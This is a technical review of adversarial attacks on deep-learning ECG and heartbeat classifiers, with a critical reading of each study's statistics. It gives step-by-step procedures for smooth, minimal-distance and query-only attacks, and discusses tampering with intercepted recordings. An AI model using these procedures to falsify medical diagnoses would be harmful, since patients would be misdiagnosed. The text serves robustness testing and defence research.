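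Later results suggest that a single run can still miss adversarial examples. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) tested an image network that had trained on attacked examples. Increasing the attack to as many as 100 steps reduced the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9%. The evaluator tested a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points, so chance could account for part of the difference but probably not all of it. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that as few as three random starts raised the attack's success rate on each of its four image datasets, though the ranking of the networks did not change.

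Restarts should matter most when the first run often fails. If a single run already fools the network on 99% of beats, restarts can add little. If it fools the network on 60%, a tester can't tell without restarts whether the other 40% are safe or the search got stuck.

### Square waves on the trace

FGSM changes every sample by +ε or −ε, except where the gradient is zero or the value reaches the end of its range. Plotted on its own, the perturbation is a series of rectangular pulses. It jumps by 2ε wherever the gradient changes sign between neighbouring samples. With ε = 0.02 in a window of 1.5 mV, the jump is 60 µV within 8 milliseconds, on a trace that is nearly flat between the waves.

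PGD reduces this effect only slightly. Each sample still moves by a full α at every step, however small its gradient, and many samples end up at one of the two limits. The method does not make neighbouring samples move together. Han and colleagues show an example with visible square waves and say that a physician would probably realise it was not a real ECG.

Adversarial perturbations are easier to see in a plotted signal than in an image. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) compares changing one point of a plotted signal to changing an entire line of an image. The eye follows the plotted line from left to right, whereas the pixels surrounding a changed pixel help hide it. *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* reports that attacks adapted from images leave sawtooth patterns and spikes in time series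 that people can easily see.

A perturbation's jaggedness is separate from its size. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) measured the fine, rapid variation in images before and after an attack. FGSM raised this measure to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its original value, and PGD to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum amplitude left it almost unchanged, at 0.99 times. So two perturbations with the same ε, such as the same limit in microvolts, can differ greatly in how easily a person or a program notices them.

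The jagged part also contains frequencies that the recording device would have filtered out. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε from one sample to the next, at 300 samples per second, is a 150 Hz signal, but the hand-held device that made the 2017 challenge recordings passes only 0.5 to 40 Hz.

### Smooth adversarial perturbations

Han and colleagues call their solution the smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). It uses convolution, which here means replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel and sum to 1, with the weight d samples from the centre proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). A larger σ spreads the weights more evenly.

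The smallest kernel covers five samples with σ = 1. Before scaling, its weights are 0.135, 0.607, 1, 0.607 and 0.135, which add up to 2.484. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.054, 0.244, 0.403, 0.244 and 0.054.

If the signal alternates between +10 and −10, the average around a +10 sample is 10 × (0.403 − 2 × 0.244 + 2 × 0.054), or about 0.23, so the kernel removes about 98% of the alternation. If the signal is a constant 10, the average is also 10, because the weights add up to 1. A jump from −10 to +10 becomes a slope of −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9 and 10.

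Han and colleagues use five kernels, with sizes of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and σ values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and average the results. The attacked recording is:

x′(θ) = x + (1/5) · Σ (θ ⊛ Kⱼ)

⊛ stands for convolution, Kⱼ is the j-th kernel, and θ is a raw perturbation with one value per sample. The attack adjusts θ, but the network receives only the smoothed version. If every value of θ stays between −10 and +10, two neighbouring samples of the smoothed perturbation can differ by at most about 3.3, compared with 20 under plain PGD.

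SAP includes the smoothing in the search because smoothing a finished PGD perturbation, though easier, would destroy some of the fine detail that fooled the network. The gradient with respect to θ therefore accounts for the smoothing, and because the kernels are symmetrical, it is a smoothed copy of the ordinary gradient. A large gradient at one sample has little effect if its neighbours' gradients have the opposite sign, so the attack concentrates the perturbation in stretches of signal where many neighbouring gradients have the same sign.

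The full procedure has two stages:

1. Run ordinary PGD on the recording with ε = 10, α = 1 and 20 steps, starting from the unaltered recording.
2. Use the resulting perturbation as the first value of θ.
3. Smooth θ with the five kernels, add the result to the recording, and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and move each value of θ by 1 in the direction of its sign.
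5. Clip each value of θ to the range from −10 to +10.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 40 updates.

Clipping θ also keeps the finished perturbation within the budget, because a weighted average of values between −10 and +10 can't fall outside that range. Forty updates are enough to move a value from one limit to the other and back. Chen and colleagues also aim for smoothness, but they add a roughness penalty to the quantity they minimise.

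The kernel widths are set in samples, so the time they cover changes when these settings are copied to a dataset with a different sampling rate. The widest kernel, 19 samples, covers 63 milliseconds at 300 samples per second. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) used SAP on the same recordings and on a second collection sampled 500 times per second, where 19 samples cover 38 milliseconds. On Kachuee's beats, sampled 125 times per second, they cover 152 milliseconds, which is longer than a normal QRS complex. A kernel of seven or nine samples would be closer to the original 63 milliseconds. The convolution would also spread the perturbation into the zeros that pad each beat, so the attack has to reset those zeros after smoothing in each iteration.

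### How often the rhythm classifier failed

Han and colleagues used smooth adversarial perturbations (SAP) on their 13-layer rhythm classifier and changed the label of 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. That figure combines targeted attacks on atrial fibrillation recordings with untargeted attacks on the other classes.

The later journal version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020), gives the targeted success rate for each pair of source and target classes. The denominator is the number of recordings that the network assigned to the source class before the attack.

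| Target class | From Normal | From AF | From Other | From Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| AF | 57% | – | 76% | 64% |
| Other | 55% | 87% | – | 57% |
| Noise | 13% | 22% | 20% | – |

The rate for AF to Normal is also 74%, but it measures something different from the 74% in the preprint, so the two figures are easy to confuse. In *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Medical Xpress wrongly reported that the network had mistaken 74% of normal ECGs for AF. The table gives 57% for that error.

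The attack turned AF into Other even more often, in 87% of cases. Other is also a wrong label, but a doctor who sees it still knows that something is abnormal. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could choose whichever target works for each recording, so the untargeted success rate for AF must be at least 87%.

Attacks aimed at the noise class succeeded much less often than those aimed at any other class, at rates between 13% and 22%. The smoothing may be part of the reason, because a small, smooth perturbation doesn't imitate a noisy recording well. Another possible reason is that only 3% of the collection is noisy, so the network had few such examples to learn from. The results in the table aren't enough to separate these explanations, but a comparison with plain PGD at the same budget would help.

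Some of the percentages are based on few recordings. If the journal version, like the preprint, tested on a tenth of the collection, the test set would have had about 76 AF recordings and 28 noisy ones. The margin of error would then be roughly ten percentage points for the AF rates and 15 or more for the Noise rates. The gap between 74% for AF to Normal and 57% for Normal to AF is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

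These rates are also lower than those of ECGadv, which caused 97.2% of correctly classified AF recordings to be classified as Normal, but the two attacks can't be compared on success rate alone. ECGadv let the size of the change vary to suit the recording, while SAP had to stay within 10. SAP as the preprint describes it also makes a single run from a fixed starting point, and restarts might have found errors that it missed. Its rates are best taken as a minimum for what an attacker could do within the same limit.

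### What the clinicians saw

Two specialists, one in medicine and one in cardiac electrophysiology (the heart's electrical activity), took part in two tests. The first checked whether the attack had changed the diagnosis. The specialists looked at 250 pairs, each an original recording and its altered copy, and judged whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%.

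Han and colleagues' preprint confusingly states that the model misdiagnosed 98.6% of the signals that the method created. That figure is exactly 246.5 divided by 250, so it measures the clinicians' agreement. If all 250 altered copies had fooled the network, the sentence may mean that 98.6% of them were genuine errors, because a person would have kept the original label. Either way, 98.6% is not the attack's success rate, which is 74%.

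The test is also limited because showing someone two nearly identical traces and asking whether they belong to the same class encourages them to say yes. In a stricter test, participants would diagnose each recording in a mix of altered and unaltered ones, without seeing the originals of the altered recordings.

In the second test, the clinicians had to identify the altered recording in each pair. They saw 100 pairs made with plain PGD and 100 made with SAP. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

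| Attack | Altered recording correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 95% |
| SAP | 62% on average (65% for the electrophysiologist, 59% for the other clinician) |

Smoothing made the change much harder to see, but the preprint's claim that the smoothed examples are indistinguishable from the originals is too strong. The clinicians would average 62% if they recognised the altered trace in about a quarter of the pairs and guessed the rest. For plain PGD, the same calculation gives nine in ten pairs recognised. Guessing alone would be very unlikely to produce the electrophysiologist's score of 65 out of 100, but it could more easily produce the other clinician's 59.

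A doctor reading a single recording at work would probably find alterations harder to detect than the two clinicians in this test did. The clinicians knew that one trace in each pair was altered and had the original for comparison. However, two clinicians are a very small sample, and someone who had studied many smoothed examples might learn what to look for.

Han and colleagues suggest that people resist these perturbations because they read coarse features, such as the RR interval and the shape of the P wave, which a small change hardly affects. They propose encouraging networks to rely on such features too. The clinicians' answers fit this explanation but do not test it, because the study did not measure which features the clinicians or the network used.

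### Are such examples rare?

Han and colleagues ran three tests, each starting from examples that already fooled the network, to look for evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points among correctly classified recordings. If an example were isolated, the slightest disturbance would stop it from fooling the network.

They added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to an altered recording, smoothed the whole perturbation again with the same five kernels, and clipped it to the budget. They did this 1,000 times for one recording, and the network misclassified every result. Across the test set, the network still misclassified 87.6% of the successful adversarial examples.

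They then spliced the 1,000 variants together. Wherever two variants crossed, they joined the left part of one to the right part of the other, so the new trace had no break. The network also misclassified all of these spliced traces.

For the last test, they took the highest and lowest values at each moment across the 1,000 variants, which form a band around the original trace. They drew a random value from the band at every moment, smoothed the result and gave it to the network. They repeated this 1,000 times, and again every trace caused an error.

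The results make it unlikely that the examples are isolated points, but the disturbances were milder than they seem. Smoothing with the five kernels reduces the standard deviation of the random noise from 5 to about 1.5, which is small next to a perturbation that can reach 10. Smoothing also averages many independent draws from the band into each sample, so the trace stays near the middle of the band, close to the average of variants that already worked. The test hardly sampled the edges of the band, so it does not establish the preprint's claim that all the smooth signals in the band are adversarial.

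The splicing and band tests also use the one recording that the preprint illustrates. A fair noise control for SAP must also be smooth. To make one, a tester can draw θ at random, smooth it with the same kernels, scale the result to the size of the attack and add it to the clean recording.

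## Perturbations built by minimising a distance

Some attacks look for the smallest change to an input that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for an error within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The result for each input is therefore a distance, rather than just whether the attack succeeded. The best-known of these attacks is Carlini–Wagner, which ECGadv adapts to ECGs by replacing the L2 norm with a measure of smoothness.

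### The Carlini–Wagner objective

The goal is the smallest perturbation δ for which the network labels x + δ as the target class, t. An optimiser can't work with the label itself, because the label stays the same until the moment it changes and so gives no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced it with a penalty that falls gradually:

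minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

‖δ‖² is the squared L2 norm, and the constant c sets the weight of the misclassification term f relative to the size of the change. With the confidence setting κ at 0, f is the amount by which the target's logit falls below the largest logit, and it reaches zero when the two are equal.

Suppose a V beat has logits of 5.0 for V, 3.0 for F, 2.1 for N and 0 for S and Q. If the target is N, the margin to close is 5.0 − 2.1 = 2.9. Lowering the V logit and raising the N logit until both equal 3.55 would close it. If the F logit rose to 4 in the process, f would measure the gap between F and N instead, so the attack could not stop with the beat misclassified as F.

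Suppose that the beat has 120 real samples, that the attack leaves the padding alone, and that the network is linear near the beat. Moving any of 20 samples around the QRS complex by one unit in the right direction narrows the margin by 1.0, and moving any of the other 100 narrows it by 0.1. The change that closes a margin of 2.9 with the smallest L2 norm is proportional to these amounts. It moves the 20 samples by 0.138 each and the rest by 0.014 each, which narrows the margin by 2.76 + 0.14 = 2.9. Its L2 norm is 0.63.

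An attack with an L∞ limit would change all 120 samples by the same amount, 0.097, because 0.097 × (20 + 10) = 2.9. This change has an L2 norm of 1.06. In a window spanning 1.5 mV, it would move each sample by 145 µV, while the Carlini–Wagner attack moves samples by 207 µV around the QRS complex and 21 µV elsewhere.

### The search for c

In the linear example, the best perturbation for a given c is c/2 times the weights, as long as the margin remains positive. This perturbation reduces the margin by 10.5c. With c = 0.1, the reduction is only 1.05, and the label stays V. The margin reaches zero at c = 0.276, and any larger c gives the same perturbation.

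Real networks are not linear, so with a large c the search can settle on a needlessly large change, because its first steps go wherever f falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but was less effective at keeping the change small. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. For the example beat, the attack works with c at 1 and 0.5, fails at 0.25 and works at 0.375, and further halving of the interval converges on 0.276.

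*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library of attacks, describes a version that doubles c when necessary and stops once c exceeds an upper bound. The search can therefore fail because the bound is too low, so a tester should raise it before calling a beat robust.

The method takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Five PGD runs of 20 steps take 100 steps in total. Carlini and Wagner found that 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result, so a tester can skip most of the steps. Fixing c in advance also speeds up the attack, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents the library that ECGadv uses.

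Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the worst produced changes about three times as large as the best. The version that used logits did best because probabilities hardly change when a network is confident. If the V logit were 15 instead of 5, raising the N logit by 0.1 would raise the probability of N by less than a millionth. An attack based on probabilities would then need an enormous c to start changing the beat, and that c would be far too large once the beat neared the class boundary.

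With κ = 0, the altered beat lies almost exactly on that boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that a slight further change may undo such an example. Saving the beat to a file can introduce such a change, since rounding to the 5 µV steps of the MIT-BIH recordings moves each sample by up to 2.5 µV. This could shift the example beat's margin back toward its original class by up to 0.05. Setting κ to 0.1 would prevent the rounding from undoing the example, because the penalty would keep falling until N led by 0.1.

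The altered beat must also stay within the input range. For inputs from 0 to 1, Carlini and Wagner write each altered sample as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w, which can take any value. In a Kachuee beat, the padding is exactly 0 and the highest peak is exactly 1. The w for these values would be infinite, so the code has to stretch the range very slightly.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimate the smallest change without any constant to tune. For a linear network, the L2 distance to the boundary with another class is the margin between the two logits divided by the L2 norm of the margin's gradient. DeepFool works as follows:

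1. Compute this distance for every wrong class.
2. Move the input straight towards the nearest boundary, by the computed distance.
3. If the label has not changed, recompute the gradients at the new point and repeat.
4. Enlarge the total change by 2%, so that the input crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it.

In the example beat, the margin to N is 2.9 and its gradient has a norm of 4.58, so N is 0.63 away. The margin to F is 2.0, but if its gradient has a norm of 2.5, F is 0.80 away. DeepFool would perturb the beat toward N, although F has the second-highest logit.

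DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest change that fools the network. In tests on image networks, it found changes about a fifth as large as those of FGSM on one digit classifier and less than a tenth as large on two photograph classifiers. The comparison favours DeepFool because it measured changes by the L2 norm, which FGSM does not minimise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave FGSM a single ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, which was larger than necessary for many of them.

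DeepFool is an untargeted attack, so to measure how close V beats are to N, a tester has to compute only the distance to N in step 1 and continue until the classifier labels the beat N. A tester can also use the Carlini–Wagner attack to look for the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong label, by targeting each of the four wrong classes and keeping the smallest result.

Both methods are still in use. *QShield* (2026) describes the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner as a highly recommended test for defences and DeepFool as a useful measure of a network's minimum vulnerability. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) uses a variant of DeepFool as the baseline for a new attack on ECGs.

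### Attacks without the gradient

All of these methods need the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can collect ECGs, label them with the target network and train a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then runs any white-box method against the substitute and submits the altered ECGs to the target to see which ones still cause the error.

A minimal change is a poor choice for such a transfer because it ends at the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary lies somewhere else. A higher κ allows for this difference by pushing the example further past the substitute's boundary. In the example beat, requiring N to lead by 3 means shifting the score difference by 5.9 instead of 2.9, which doubles the L2 norm to 1.29. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence examples from an undefended image network to fool a defended one. For time series, *GENADA* (2026) still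 describes designing perturbations that transfer as an active research direction.

Decision-based attacks skip the substitute and use only the label that the target network returns. Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, applied one of them, the Boundary Attack, to the rhythm classifier that Chen and colleagues had attacked with ECGadv. It begins with a large change and shrinks it:

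1. Start from a real recording that the network already assigns to the target class.
2. Draw random noise and remove the part of it that points towards or away from the original recording.
3. Step in the remaining direction, keeping the distance to the original the same.
4. Take a small step towards the original.
5. Ask the network for a label. Keep the new recording if it is still in the target class, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
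6. Enlarge the steps if most attempts succeed, shrink them if most fail, and repeat from step 2.

Plain random noise made the result visibly jagged, so Lam and colleagues smoothed the noise with a weighted average over 41 samples (137 milliseconds). This width gave the smoothest results on their ten worst cases.

The attack took 31,564 queries per recording on average, or almost nine hours at one query per second. Limiting queries per user would slow it down a great deal, although an attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

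Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, used HopSkipJump, a successor to the Boundary Attack that needs fewer queries. It finds a point on the decision boundary and estimates the gradient there from the classifier's labels for many randomly altered copies of that point. On another rhythm classifier for the 2017 challenge recordings, the median L2 distance from the original was 42.8 with 2,500 queries and 19.7 with 15,000. The team judged the closest examples practically indistinguishable from the originals but did not ask any cardiologists.

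### ECGadv and the shape of a curve

Chen and colleagues' attack on stored recordings assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights and can edit the file, as a hacker could after intercepting a recording on its way from a home monitor to a cloud service. (Their separate attack on live signals also has to work despite filtering and unknown timing.) Substituting another person's ECG would be easier, but ECGs differ from person to person, so a system could catch the swap by comparing the file with the patient's earlier recordings. A small perturbation leaves the patient's own trace largely intact.

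ECGadv minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective with κ = 0 and no limit on the input range, but uses a new distance measure. The L2 norm adds up the changes at each sample regardless of their order, whereas people judge a curve by its overall shape. When ECGadv minimised L2, it produced small consecutive peaks that almost never occur in a heart rhythm.

One alternative is dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves in time to line up their features before comparing them. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which its similarity rankings were closer to people's than those of L2-type distances. Soft-DTW is a version with a usable gradient, but its computing time grows with the square of the recording's length. On the same processor, one iteration took 12.28 seconds with Soft-DTW and 0.05 seconds with L2. An attack takes hundreds of iterations, and 300 would take about an hour with Soft-DTW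 and 15 seconds with L2. Chen and colleagues' Soft-DTW example also has suspicious spikes, and they left the method out of their main tests.

They chose a simpler measure, which also takes 0.05 seconds:

d(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

This is the variance of the steps between neighbouring samples of the perturbation. The smaller it is, the smoother the perturbation.

All the perturbations below have an RMS amplitude of 10 µV on a 30-second recording sampled at 300 Hz, so they have the same L2 norm.

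| Perturbation | Smoothness penalty (µV²) |
|---|---|
| Constant shift | 0 |
| Straight ramp | 0 |
| Wave with one cycle every 10 seconds | 0.0004 |
| Wave with one cycle per second | 0.04 |
| Wave with 10 cycles per second | 4.4 |
| Random noise | 200 |
| Alternation between +10 and −10 µV | 400 |

### A straight ramp costs nothing

The penalty is zero whenever δ is a straight line, because all its steps are then equal and their variance is zero. Chen and colleagues mistakenly claim that a penalty of zero means δ is constant, so the altered trace has exactly the original shape. A ramp that climbs 2 mV over 30 seconds also has a penalty of zero, although by the end it has raised the trace by twice the height of a typical R-peak.

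Slow drift therefore adds almost nothing to the distance. A wave with a 10-second period that swings by 1 mV from top to bottom adds about a quarter as much as random noise with a standard deviation of 1 µV, which is too small to see.

The penalty still has some use, because real recordings drift too, and a doctor would probably blame a loose electrode or a moving patient. Filtering is a bigger problem for the attacker. ECG software routinely removes slow drift, so a perturbation that relied on drift would stop working in any system that filters the recording after the tampering.

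Two features of ECGadv limit the effect. It keeps the altered recording at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that the system's normalisation can't undo the change, which rules out a constant shift. A ramp usually adds variance, so the heartbeats have to shrink slightly to compensate, making the perturbation a little less smooth. Chen and colleagues also tested a combined penalty, which adds 0.01 times the squared L2 norm. With this addition, the penalty for a ramp from −0.5 to +0.5 in normalised units is about 7.5 instead of zero.

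*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* makes the related criticism that another attack with a smoothness term overlooks local features and the frequencies in the signal. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds no established way to measure the smoothness of adversarial perturbations and proposes its own measures, one of which compares a perturbation with a smoothed copy of itself.

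### Success on 12 source–target pairs

Chen and colleagues attacked 360 recordings from each of the Normal, AF and Other classes, plus 220 noisy recordings, and tried to push every recording into each of the three wrong classes. Success rates for the different pairs of true and target classes ranged from 95% to 100% with the L2 distance and from 99.7% to 100% with the smoothness penalty. The combined penalty reached 100% for every pair.

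| Pair | L2 | Smoothness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other to Normal | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| AF to Normal | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Other to AF | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Noise to Normal | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Each of the other eight pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combined penalty succeeded on every recording, so every recording has an adversarial version. The search with L2 failed to find one for 31 recordings, but this is not evidence that those recordings were safe.

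Lam and colleagues compared the sizes of the changes made by ECGadv and their own Boundary Attack by running both on the same 120 combinations of recording and target, ten per pair.

| Average over 120 attacks | ECGadv | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 28.5 | 10.9 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.0204 | 0.0171 |

An L2 norm of 28.5 over 9,000 samples is an RMS change of 0.30 standard deviations. For a recording with a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, that is about 60 µV, compared with 23 µV for the Boundary Attack.

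Surprisingly, the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, did better than ECGadv, which uses the exact gradient. It was ahead on L2 and also, by 16%, on smoothness, the measure ECGadv was minimising. The different objectives therefore don't explain the result, and ECGadv's search must often have stopped well short of the smallest change. Distances from this kind of attack are upper limits on the true minimum, so a network with larger distances may just have been harder to search.

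### What raters and cardiologists saw

Chen and colleagues recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each trial showed an original recording and two altered versions, and the rater chose the version closer to the original. There were three comparisons of 600 sets each, and five people judged every set, for a total of 9,000 answers.

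| Comparison | Share of sets won by majority vote |
|---|---|
| Smoothness against L2 | 81% to 19% |
| Combined against L2 | 84% to 16% |
| Smoothness against combined | 60% to 40% |

The 81% is the share of sets in which most of the five raters preferred the smooth version. At least four raters preferred it in 59% of the sets, and in another 23% the vote was three to two. This is good evidence that the smoothness penalty matches people's idea of similar curves better than L2 does. It doesn't show that the changes were invisible, because the raters had to pick one version even if both looked wrong.

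In a different test, Chen and colleagues asked three cardiologists to sort 48 shuffled traces into the four classes. The traces were 12 original recordings (six Normal, three AF and three Other) and three altered versions of each, one per penalty. The cardiologists gave every altered trace the same class as its original, but the network misclassified all 36.

The 48 traces come from only 12 recordings, so they are weaker evidence than 48 separate recordings would be. If the alteration changed a cardiologist's reading of one recording in five, a sample of 12 would still show no change about 7% of the time. Only six of the recordings had an arrhythmia to hide. If the alteration changed the reading of one in three of these, a sample of six would show no change about 9% of the time. Having three readers does not triple the sample, because they all saw the same recordings. Each reader also saw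 four versions of every recording and may have recognised some.

The panel's results also do not support the smoothness penalty, because the L2 versions, which the online raters liked least, did just as well with the cardiologists. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the cardiologists relied on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but thought that the instrument might have caused them. The test therefore supports the claim that the changes did not alter the diagnosis in these 12 cases, and it gives some sign that they did not arouse suspicion. Han and colleagues asked their two clinicians to pick out the altered traces, but nobody asked the cardiologists to do this.

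Lam and colleagues used an even smaller panel of two physicians. They counted an attack as successful if the physicians gave the original and altered signals the same class and the network gave the altered one the target class. By that standard, the Boundary Attack succeeded in 98.3% of the 120 cases and ECGadv in all of them.

### When to minimise and when to use PGD

PGD is the better choice when the tester already has a size limit, for example because cardiologists have agreed that they would overlook a 20 µV perturbation. It gives the robust accuracy at that limit directly. It is also fast enough for testing tens of thousands of beats and for adversarial training, which needs new attacked examples throughout.

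Minimising a distance makes more sense when nobody can justify a particular limit on the perturbation. The tester can then report how far V beats are from being classified as N and compare that with the distance from N to V, or compare two networks without choosing an ε that may favour one of them. Minimisation also suits measures such as smoothness, which have no simple clipping step.

The summary distance should be the median over all attacked beats, counting each failure as larger than any success. An average over successes alone can make an attack that often fails look better than one that rarely does. In Carlini and Wagner's hardest test, a version of f based on probabilities had an average distance of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the version based on logits. But the probability version succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones, while the logit version succeeded on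 every image.

The search also has to use the same norm as the limit. In the example beat, the smallest L2 change moves 20 samples by 0.138, which exceeds an L∞ limit of 0.1. A tester who relied on that result would count the beat as safe at ε = 0.1, although PGD could change its predicted class to N by moving every sample by 0.097.

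## What attacks do to undefended heartbeat classifiers

In the best-documented tests on MIT-BIH beats, perturbations of about 75 µV, half the height of a typical P wave, made two undefended networks mislabel almost every beat. These tests count any wrong label as a successful attack, so they show that V beats are mislabeled but not how often they are labeled N.

### Accuracy at each budget

Ma and Liang attacked two networks that they had trained with cross-entropy loss and no defence. One was the Kachuee network, and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler design in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They used untargeted PGD, with 20 or 100 steps, and the black-box method SPSA.

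The microvolt figures below assume a 10-second window that spans 1.5 mV.

| ε (model units) | ε in µV | Kachuee network, PGD with 20 steps | Kachuee network, PGD with 100 steps | Kachuee network, SPSA | MLP, PGD (20 or 100 steps) | MLP, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 77% | 76% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| 0.03 | 45 | 20% | 18% | 14% | 19% | 17% |
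| 0.05 | 75 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 150 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Kachuee network loses half its accuracy at an ε of about 0.02, estimated by linear interpolation between the results at 0.01 and 0.03. That is 30 µV, or six of the smallest voltage steps in the MIT-BIH recordings. The MLP, which has no convolutional layers, fails at similar values of ε, so the weakness isn't specific to the Kachuee design.

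SPSA, which has no access to the weights, did at least as well as PGD, so keeping the weights secret does little to protect these networks from an attacker who can read their output scores. A limit on queries would help more, because SPSA needs about 205,000 evaluations to attack one beat at one perturbation budget (100 rounds with 2,048 samples per gradient estimate).

SPSA's small lead at ε = 0.01 may be chance, because it ran on only 810 beats, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. PGD's steps may also have been too large. Ma and Liang's later paper gives 0.01 as the default step size. With that step and a budget of 0.01, PGD can only leave a sample where it is or move it to one of the two limits. The 76% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the network's accuracy at 15 µV.

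The PGD formula in both papers limits only the size of the change, so the attack could apparently alter the zeros that pad the end of each beat. An attacker who can edit only the ECG itself would have fewer samples to alter and might need to make somewhat larger changes.

### Smooth perturbations and random noise

Unlike the earlier paper, *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Liang, 2021) also tested networks against 100 steps of SAP, the smoothed attack of Han and colleagues, and against uniform random noise with the same maximum amplitude. The plain networks appear to be the ones from 2020, because their accuracies under 100-step PGD match to two decimal places, so the PGD results are not an independent repeat.

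These are the accuracies of the Kachuee network:

| ε | PGD | SAP | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 76.3% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.03 | 17.7% | 48.0% | 93.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 18.0% | 93.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 92.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.3% |

(The network in the SAP column has a slightly different clean accuracy, so it may be a separately trained copy.)

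Comparing PGD with uniform noise at the same ε favours PGD, because PGD pushes many samples all the way to the limit, while the noise is spread between −ε and +ε and has an RMS size of only 0.58ε. But noise at ε = 0.1 has an RMS size of 0.058, which is more than PGD can reach at ε = 0.05. The network still labels 92% of those noisy beats correctly, against 1.6% under PGD, so the loss of accuracy depends on the design of the perturbation.

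The size of the gap also fits the linear explanation of adversarial examples. For a linear score with 187 equal weights, a typical draw of uniform noise needs a maximum amplitude about 24 times that of the best perturbation to move the score as far. In the table, noise at 0.3 does about as much damage as PGD at 0.01, a ratio of 30. The calculation is crude because noise pushes a beat away from the class boundary as often as towards it, so the agreement is better than one might expect.

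SAP reduced the network's accuracy less than PGD did at every budget, except where both attacks reduced it to zero. This is partly because SAP's perturbations have to be smooth. Ma and Liang also kept SAP's default kernels, which are too wide for beats sampled 125 times per second. Narrower kernels would probably give results between the two columns.

Ma and Liang say beats attacked with PGD are hardly recognisable to the eye above ε = 0.1. They did not have clinicians relabel the altered beats, so nobody has checked whether the true label still applies at 0.03 or 0.05, where most of the damage happens.

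The 2021 paper reports a robust accuracy of 43.57% under PGD for the plain Kachuee network, although that network gets everything wrong at ε = 0.1. Ma and Liang calculate this figure by averaging the network's accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.1, which gives about 20%, multiplying that average by the clean accuracy, and taking the square root. The result is not the accuracy at any single budget, and a network with a high clean accuracy can get a respectable score while failing against quite small perturbations.

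### Which frequencies do the damage

PGD can change a beat at any frequency. Tiwari, in *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Texas at Arlington, examined which frequencies matter most. Tiwari attacked classifiers of MIT-BIH heartbeats with FGSM and PGD, and then with attacks restricted to chosen frequency bands. (The thesis also covers seizure detection from brain recordings.)

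A restricted attack uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A tester can build one on top of PGD:

1. Take an ordinary PGD step.
2. Transform the perturbation into its frequencies.
3. Set every frequency outside the permitted band to zero.
4. Transform the result back into a signal.
5. If any sample exceeds ε, scale down the whole perturbation. Clipping single samples would bring back the forbidden frequencies.
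6. Repeat from step 1.

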